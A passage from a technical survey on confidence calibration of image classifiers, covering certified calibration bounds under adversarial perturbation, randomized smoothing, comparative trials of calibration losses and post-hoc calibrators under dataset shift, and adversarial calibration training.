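Pushing every confidence to its worst extreme does not always maximise ECE, because the confidence errors of right and wrong answers in the same bin can cancel. Suppose 80% of answers are right, the bins are 0.1 wide, and an attacker can move confidences between 0.75 and 0.85 for right answers and between 0.65 and 0.75 for wrong ones. The Brier score is worst when every confidence is 0.75. All the answers then fall in one bin with an accuracy of 0.80, so ECE is only 0.05. If the attacker instead lowers the confidence of the wrong answers to 0.69, they move into the bin below, and ECE rises to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.34, although the Brier score improves.

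To do the most damage, the attacker must therefore choose a bin for every prediction and a confidence within that bin. Bin choices are discrete and confidences are continuous, so this is a mixed-integer program. With 15 bins and 2,000 predictions, there can be up to 15²⁰⁰⁰ assignments. Emde and colleagues search for a good one with ADMM, an algorithm that adjusts in turn the assignments, the confidences and the penalties for breaking the constraints. The search took less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions and found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than those found by gradient ascent on a smoothed version of ECE.

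ADMM is not guaranteed to find the maximum of such a problem, so the "approximate certified calibration error" it returns may be lower than the worst ECE that the confidence bounds allow. The certified Brier score does not have this weakness. The argument behind the 1 − q/K limit for calibration attacks also gives a simple upper bound on ECE, the average distance between confidence and correctness. In the binning example this bound is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35, close to the 0.34 that the attacker can reach.

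### Training against calibration attacks

Emde and colleagues also tried to improve the certified values with adversarial calibration training. It generates perturbations that maximise either the Brier score or the approximate calibration error, then trains the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. They applied it for ten passes through the data to smoothed CIFAR-10 networks that had already gone through ordinary adversarial training. As a control, they gave the same networks extra adversarial training of the ordinary kind. The table gives the approximate certified calibration error in percent, for the best-calibrated network among those close to the highest certified accuracy:

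| Radius | Certified accuracy | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary attacks | Brier attacks | Calibration-error attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.20 | 74–78 | 27.8 | 27.2 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| 0.50 | 56–59 | 49.3 | 42.7 | 41.3 | 42.2 |
| 1.00 | 35–38 | 56.4 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 47.1 |

Extra training of any kind produced most of the improvement at a radius of 0.5. Attacks on calibration error did clearly better than the control only at a radius of 1. The certified Brier score also fell furthest there, from 0.363 to 0.249, compared with 0.319 for the control. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and two other small-image datasets, but the gains on ImageNet were only one or two percentage points.

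Even the improved bounds are weak. An ECE bound of about 47% still allows severe miscalibration, and it covers only inputs whose predicted class is certified at that radius. An attacker might cause a confident error on any other input, so the Brier bound for those inputs is 1. If 60% of inputs were certified with a Brier bound of 0.29, the bound for the whole set would be 0.6 × 0.29 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.57.

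### What smoothing costs

Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and for most experiments on datasets other than CIFAR-10 they certified only 500 images. Smoothing took about 3,200 of the project's roughly 5,000 GPU hours. The base network must also learn to classify noisy images, which lowers its accuracy on clean ones.

The noise level also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the certified radius is about 3.8σ at the usual error probability of 0.1%. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 therefore cannot certify any image at a radius of 1. Adding more noise raises this limit but obscures more of the image.

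These radii are small compared with ordinary changes to a photograph. Brightening a CIFAR image by a tenth of the full range changes it by a Euclidean norm of up to 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5, more than twice the largest radius Emde and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. Even the usual maximum-norm limit of 8/255 allows a Euclidean norm of 1.74, which can be certified only for heavily smoothed networks.

### Certificates for distribution shift

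Smoothing can cover some larger changes if the noise acts on something other than pixel values. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) randomly change the colour, hue, or brightness and saturation of each image before classifying it. They measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance ε, the smallest average change that turns the original population of images into the new one. Because ε limits only the average, an attacker can make large changes to some images if the changes to others are small, which a fixed limit per image would not allow. Unlike importance weighting, the method does not need the two populations to overlap.

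If the random changes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, accuracy on the new population differs from the original accuracy by at most erf(ε / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function and ε is the average change between the two populations. An average change of 0.1σ can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and one of 0.5σ by at most 20. Each prediction needs only one randomly changed copy of the image instead of thousands.

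Kumar and colleagues use this result to certify accuracy, but their theorem holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1 that depends on a single input and its label. The top-label Brier score is such an average, so the same limit applies to how much it can rise. The theorem does not cover ECE, because ECE depends on which predictions share a bin.

The theorem requires a transformation for which applying it twice is the same as applying it once at the combined strength. The effects of fog or a new scanner can't be described that simply. The theorem also assumes that labels stay fixed, which excludes any shift in how common the classes are. A certificate for colour changes would cover the two-group example only if a change of colour could turn the easy images into the hard ones.

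## Comparative trials of calibration methods

A paper that proposes a calibration method usually tests it against a few rivals on CIFAR or ImageNet images with synthetic damage. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, proposed no method of their own. They trained 420 networks on eight image tasks, using five training losses. They then applied ten post-hoc calibrators, which are methods such as temperature scaling that correct the confidence of a finished network. The shifts came from new places, machines and populations:

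| Task | Classes | What changes in the shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Subpopulations within each class |
| Entity30 | 30 | Subpopulations within each class |
| CameLyon, tissue slides | 2 | Hospital and staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, share with disease |
| Retinal images | 5 | Equipment, country, share with disease |
| EMBED, mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | Location, mix of species |
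| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs give way to paintings, sketches and clip art |

When training from scratch, the team used six network designs per task, from the small MobileNet to a Vision Transformer. They measured ECE and the Brier score on familiar and shifted images. Some of the shifted sets are small (one mammography scanner supplied only 498 images), so patterns that recur across tasks are more reliable than any single comparison.

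### Losses that hold confidence down

Write p_y for the probability a network gives to the true class and K for the number of classes. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, −log p_y. The trial compared it with three alternatives:

- Label smoothing changes the target for the true class from 1 to 1 − λ + λ/K and sets every other target to λ/K.
- Entropy regularisation minimises −log p_y − αH(p), where H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, so this loss rewards spreading them out.
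- Focal loss minimises −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y, which reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies confidently. At γ = 3, an example with p_y = 0.9 has a thousandth of its usual weight, and one with p_y = 0.5 has an eighth.

The fifth loss combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation. The team used λ = 0.05 and α = 0.1 on every task, because a developer cannot tune them on shifted data that do not exist yet.

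The losses limit confidence differently on a two-class example that a network can fit perfectly. Cross-entropy and focal loss both keep pushing p_y, the predicted probability of the correct class, towards 1, though focal loss pushes more weakly as p_y rises. Label smoothing is minimised at p_y = 0.975, entropy regularisation at about 0.99995, and the two together at about 0.963.

Without post-hoc correction, the combined loss had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither component of the loss performed as consistently well alone.

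After post-hoc calibration, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy. *ESD* (2023) found much the same on corrupted CIFAR images with three losses that penalise calibration error directly. Networks trained with these losses were better calibrated under shift than ordinary ones, but after temperature scaling only one of the three losses kept an advantage, and it was slight. Minderer and colleagues' label smoothing experiment had given a similar result. A special loss is therefore most useful to developers who cannot recalibrate the finished network, perhaps because they have no held-out labels.

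### Adding pictures of textures

Among single networks, the clearest improvement came from adding unrelated images to the calibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues took images from Textures, a collection of surface patterns unrelated to any of the eight tasks, and gave each image a target of 1/K for each of the K classes. They then fitted the calibrator to these images and the ordinary held-out images together.

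The earlier animal example shows what this does to temperature scaling. Suppose 1,000 clean images give logits of 3, 1 and 0, and the network is right on 63% of them, so the best temperature is 2. Now add 100 textures on which the network is more confident, with logits of 6, 2 and 0. Because the target for a texture is an even spread, this confidence is costly, and the best temperature for the mixture rises to about 2.8. If blurred images produce the same logits as clean ones, the effect is as follows:

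| Images | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy at T = 2 | Confidence minus accuracy at T = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63% | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Blurred | 45% | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| Heavily blurred | 39% | +0.24 | +0.16 |

The textures make the network less overconfident on blurred images but underconfident on clean ones. A single temperature cannot lower confidence on blurred images without also lowering it on clean images that have the same logits.

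In the trial, the calibrators fitted with textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and the Brier score. But on five tasks (Living17, Entity30, CameLyon, the chest X-rays and the retinal images), better calibration under shift tended to go with worse calibration on familiar images. In some cases, the calibrators fitted with textures had a much higher ECE on familiar images than the others.

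The best number of textures varied by task, but adding about 10% as many textures as there were images in the held-out set was a good compromise for most tasks and calibrators. With that many textures, a calibrator usually could not improve on one kind of image without getting worse on the other.

The textures improved calibration on medical images, which look nothing like them, as well as on ordinary photographs. This suggests that, with temperature scaling, the textures work mainly by raising the temperature by a useful amount, rather than by providing information about a new scanner or hospital.

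### Energy and distance

Some calibrators give each image its own temperature. Energy-based scaling, which Kim and Kwon proposed in 2024, uses the "energy" of the logits:

F(z) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Energy preserves information that the softmax discards. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 8, 6 and 5, but their energies are −3.17 and −8.17. The method fits one bell curve, P₁, to the energies of correctly classified images and another, P₂, to those of misclassified images and textures. It then sets

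T(z) = T₀ − θ₁P₁(F(z)) + θ₂P₂(F(z))

where T₀ is the ordinary temperature and the developer fits θ₁ and θ₂. With positive θ₁ and θ₂, an energy typical of correct answers lowers the temperature and raises confidence, and an energy typical of errors does the opposite.

Kim and Kwon had reported the best results to date on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with energy-based scaling, but theirs was the only method in the comparison trained with textures. When Roschewitz and colleagues trained the other methods with the same textures, they found no significant difference between the calibrators. Temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as energy-based scaling and performed the most consistently. The statistical test used 48 combinations of task and network design, so it could have missed small differences, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the textures.

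Density-aware calibration (2023) measures how far an image's features lie from their nearest neighbours in known data, at several layers of the network. It adjusts the temperature according to those distances and works on top of another calibrator. In the trial it helped substantially on the mammograms but had little effect on Living17, Entity30 or the chest X-rays. It made calibration under shift worse on CameLyon when combined with energy-based scaling. A developer would therefore need labelled shifted images to know whether to use it.

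### Ensembles and pretrained networks

In the 2019 corruption experiments, ensembles of ten networks were the best calibrated on heavily corrupted inputs. Roschewitz and colleagues used ensembles of only three, drawn at random from the networks they had already trained. These were still better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever calibrator the team used.

Applying temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted images than applying it to the average. On familiar images, scaling the average gave the lower ECE for five of the eight tasks. Adding textures had helped single networks, but it often made ensembles worse under shift, notably on the retinal images, mammograms and tissue slides. It did even more harm on familiar images.

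One explanation is that averaging already lowers confidence. An ensemble's mean confidence can never exceed the average of its members' mean confidences, but its accuracy is often higher than theirs. If the members are calibrated on familiar images, the ensemble therefore tends to be underconfident on them, which leaves some room for accuracy to fall. These invented figures show how this could produce all three results:

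| | Familiar images (accuracy 0.85) | Shifted images (accuracy 0.62) |
|---|---|---|
| Members calibrated first | Confidence 0.78, gap −0.07 | Confidence 0.66, gap +0.04 |
| Ensemble calibrated afterwards | Confidence 0.85, gap 0.00 | Confidence 0.74, gap +0.12 |
| Members calibrated first, with textures | Confidence 0.70, gap −0.15 | Confidence 0.55, gap −0.07 |

Calibrating the average removes the underconfidence that was offsetting the shift. Textures add more of it than the shift requires.

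The trial also covered networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad collections of images. The team fine-tuned the image encoders of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE on every task. For the medical tasks, they also fine-tuned BioMedCLIP, which was pretrained on biomedical images and text. The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the calibrator. The gains were largest in Brier score, partly because the fine-tuned networks were also more accurate.

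Size does not explain why the foundation models were better calibrated. Among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a Vision Transformer that started from DINOv2 was better calibrated than one of the same size without pretraining. But the foundation models' pretraining data may have included images like the shifted ones, particularly for tasks such as DomainNet that use everyday images.

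Fine-tuned networks still benefited from calibration. Temperature scaling with textures gave the best average results over familiar and shifted images on six of the eight tasks. The lowest errors overall came from fine-tuning several foundation models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each, and averaging their predictions. This requires running several large networks for every input.

### Fitting on noisy images

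Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, proposed another way to prepare a calibrator for unknown shift. They added Gaussian noise to the held-out images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in equal steps to the level of random guessing. They then fitted ordinary calibrators to these images and tested them on changes they had not seen, such as rotation and stretching for CIFAR-10 and blur and fog for ImageNet.

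Isotonic regression, one of the calibrators they tested, fits a rising staircase that maps each raw probability to a corrected one. The table gives ECE under shift, averaged over four networks for CIFAR-10 and seven for ImageNet:

| Calibrator | Fitted on | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.223 | 0.113 |
| Temperature scaling | Clean images | 0.159 | 0.075 |
| Temperature scaling | Noisy images | 0.095 | 0.062 |
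| Isotonic regression | Clean images | 0.175 | 0.139 |
| Isotonic regression | Noisy images | 0.077 | 0.049 |

Some failures do not show up in the averages. Tomani and colleagues state that their approach beat the usual one for every network, but with temperature scaling the ECE of one ImageNet network, VGG19, rose from 0.045 to 0.093.

Fitting a temperature to noisy images raised ECE on clean images to about the level of an uncorrected network. Isotonic regression did not have this problem. If clean images mostly receive high confidence and noisy ones receive less, isotonic regression can correct each range separately because it fits a step function, whereas temperature scaling applies a single value to all images. However, ordinary isotonic regression can change predictions, although accuracy on ImageNet barely changed.

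More flexible calibration methods do not always help. Hekler and colleagues compared calibrators fitted on clean images and found that the gap between temperature-based methods and more flexible ones, including isotonic regression, narrowed as corruption became more severe.

### Judging the shift from average confidence

A calibrator fitted on noisy images applies the same correction whether the shift is large or small. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, try to adjust the correction to the test set. Their method, ACE, needs a batch of unlabelled test images and works as follows:

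1. Fit one calibrator to the ordinary held-out images.
2. Build a hard set from all the held-out images that the network gets wrong and a tenth as many that it gets right, which makes accuracy about 9%. Fit a second calibrator to this set.
3. Divide the network's mean confidence on the test images by its mean confidence on the held-out images. Call the result α.
4. Add α times the first calibrator's logits to 1 − α times the second's.

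For temperature scaling, this amounts to 1/T = α/T₁ + (1 − α)/T₂. If T₁ = 2 and T₂ = 10, and mean confidence falls from 0.8 on the held-out images to 0.6 on the test images, then α = 0.75 and T = 2.5.

Zou and colleagues also tested the noisy-image method. Both methods used spline recalibration. For a ResNet-152, ECE in percent was:

| Test set | Spline, clean images | Spline, perturbed images | Spline with ACE |
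|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, matched version | 4.5 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-V2, easiest version | 1.3 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 19.6 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 13.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.4 | 32.4 | 31.1 |

Fitting on perturbed images greatly improved calibration on the drawings and renditions. But on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is mild, it raised ECE in eight of nine comparisons across three networks. ACE avoided most of this increase and left calibration on ordinary ImageNet photographs almost unchanged. On heavily corrupted ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 with ACE had an ECE of 0.048, compared with 0.088 for a deep ensemble and 0.115 for spline recalibration alone.

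ACE's estimate of the shift was less accurate on the hardest sets, and an ECE of 31% on ImageNet-A is still very poor. ACE's gains were also smaller with temperature scaling. On ImageNet-Sketch, for example, ECE fell from 15.8% to 10.4%.

The 2025 trial tested neither ACE nor the noisy-image method, but its finding about textures is consistent with both, since all three approaches prepare the calibrator for more errors than the clean data contain. All three also involve a similar choice between clean and shifted images, which ACE handles best because it analyzes the test set first.

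### One temperature per domain

A developer with labelled data from several domains, such as different hospitals, can learn how the right temperature varies between them. Yu and colleagues fit a separate temperature for each domain, then train a linear regression to predict that temperature from the features the network computes for an image. The regression gives each new image its own temperature, so the system does not need to know which domain the image came from.

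The table gives the average ECE in percent on domains that the calibrator had not seen:

| Data and network | Uncorrected | One temperature | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet-C, ViT | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Microscope images of cells, ResNet-50 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| Photographs of landmarks, ResNet-50 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The method helped most on the cell images, where the calibrator was trained on four experimental batches and tested on 14 new ones. On the landmark images, where each domain is one contributor's photographs, it reduced ECE by only one percentage point. Some contributors had as few as 300 examples, and ECE is biased upward on samples that small, so part of the remaining 9.8% may not be real miscalibration. More flexible regression models did not improve the results significantly.

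Roschewitz and colleagues left this method out of their trial. They call it highly impractical to require calibration data from several domains that reliably represent the shifts the network will encounter. This objection is strong for a developer with data from one hospital but much weaker for one with data from twenty.

### Using unlabelled images from the target

Dong and colleagues' expectation consistency loss (2026) needs labelled source images and unlabelled images from the target population during training. It enforces their condition for calibration to survive a covariate shift, using the extra output layer's estimates of the true class probabilities. The loss groups images by the network's confidence and penalises any difference between the average estimates for source and target images in each group.

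They tested it with three collections of digits: MNIST and USPS, both handwritten, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Each collection served in turn as the target, with the other two as the source. ECE in percent was:

| Target and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Best rival | Expectation consistency | Trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 27.3 | 27.7 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
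| USPS, ResNet-20 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| SVHN, LeNet | 61.9 | 61.3 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| SVHN, DenseNet-40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 42.0 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

The loss greatly reduced ECE, but its advantage over the best rival was small. For LeNet on SVHN, the difference of 2.2 points was close to the standard deviations across ten runs (1.5 for the new loss and 1.9 for its rival). But no single rival was the best everywhere. The one that came closest to the new loss on MNIST and USPS had an ECE of 52.4% for LeNet on SVHN.

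Better calibration did not make these networks much more useful on SVHN. If the uncorrected DenseNet's calibration error was all overconfidence, it classified at most 19% of the house numbers correctly. The new loss lowered its accuracy by another percentage point. With target labels, ECE fell to about 1%, as the last column shows.

Dong and colleagues also tested the loss on ImageNet-Sketch and on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They describe its errors across all the datasets as highly competitive and frequently the lowest. The method assumes covariate shift, and a developer must retrain the network for each new target.

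### Training with adversarial inputs

Other researchers teach a network when to be less confident by using adversarial inputs during training, which they find by searching for harmful changes to an image. None of the methods described so far includes this search.

Qin, Wang, Beutel and Chi (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks tend to be worse calibrated on images that are easy to attack. They therefore smoothed labels more for images that an attack can alter less to cause an error. Suppose a network has 95% confidence and 80% accuracy on its most easily attacked images, but 99% confidence and 99% accuracy on the most resistant. Uniform smoothing would lower confidence on both groups, while adaptive smoothing softens the labels mainly for the first group, where the network is overconfident.

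The method reportedly improved calibration under distribution shift and also improved ensembles. It used the attack to rank images by how easily they could be changed into errors. Success on corrupted images therefore shows that ease of attack is a useful guide to where the network is overconfident, but it does not show that the network stays calibrated under attack.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) address attacks directly in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer on attacked images. Their version teaches it to become less confident as the change grows. For a change δ within a maximum-norm budget ε, the target for the true class is λ + (1 − λ)/K and every other class gets (1 − λ)/K, where

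λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ

With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target probability for the true class is 1 on a clean image, 0.41 when the perturbation is a tenth of the allowed budget, and 0.10 when it is half. The training attack searches for perturbations that produce high confidence in any wrong class, so the network is trained on the errors that a confidence threshold would be most likely to miss.

At test time, the system rejects predictions whose confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and his co-authors trained only on maximum-norm attacks but tested larger budgets, other norms, visible frames around the image, and inputs built from noise. They used seven attacks for each kind of change, including new ones aimed at their own defence, with up to 5,000 steps and 50 restarts, and counted the worst result. With rejection, robustness extended to kinds of attack not used in training, and clean accuracy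 was higher than with ordinary adversarial training.

Despite its name, the method lowers confidence under attack without necessarily calibrating it. If a network still classified half of the images correctly at the full attack budget but gave every image a confidence of 0.10, it would be underconfident by 40 percentage points. Rejecting such images protects the user from the errors but also discards the correct answers.

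Tomani and Buettner (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, perturb training images with FGSM at several strengths and add a loss term that penalises the difference between confidence and accuracy on these images. If accuracy at one strength is 60% and mean confidence is 85%, the term pushes confidence down towards 60% rather than all the way to a uniform distribution. A second added term encourages high entropy.

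They tested images and sequence data under a wide range of gradual shifts and reported better calibration than existing methods. The method trains on FGSM examples, but it is meant to improve calibration under ordinary shift. As with other methods trained on FGSM images, good results are weak evidence of calibration under PGD attacks.

### Whether gains carry over

There is little reason to expect methods developed for ordinary shift to work under attack. For example, training on random noise did not protect Goodfellow's networks from FGSM. Most post-hoc calibrators leave predictions unchanged, so an attack that causes a misclassification still causes it after calibration. Obadinma and colleagues' results for spline recalibration showed that good calibration on clean images does not protect the confidences either.

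In the earlier logistic example, where FGSM raised mean confidence from 88% to 89%, ACE's weight α would be 1.01, so ACE would treat the attacked images as clean. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that ACE may bring little improvement when confidence does not reflect the shift, and they give adversarial attacks as an example.

Textures would lower confidence on all images, including attacked ones, which could reduce ECE without helping the user identify which answers are wrong. The 2025 trial included no attacks, so it did not measure the size of this effect.

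There is better evidence that gains from using attacks carry over to ordinary shift. The methods of Qin and of Tomani and Buettner both improved calibration on unattacked images, and Stutz's method also reduced errors on corrupted images once the system rejected low-confidence predictions. These methods use attacks to decide how confident a network should be. That may matter more than robustness, since Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration error.

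Underconfidence on clean images, which is common after adversarial training, can also lower ECE under shift. To check for this, a tester can fit a temperature to each network on clean images and then compare the networks again on shifted ones.
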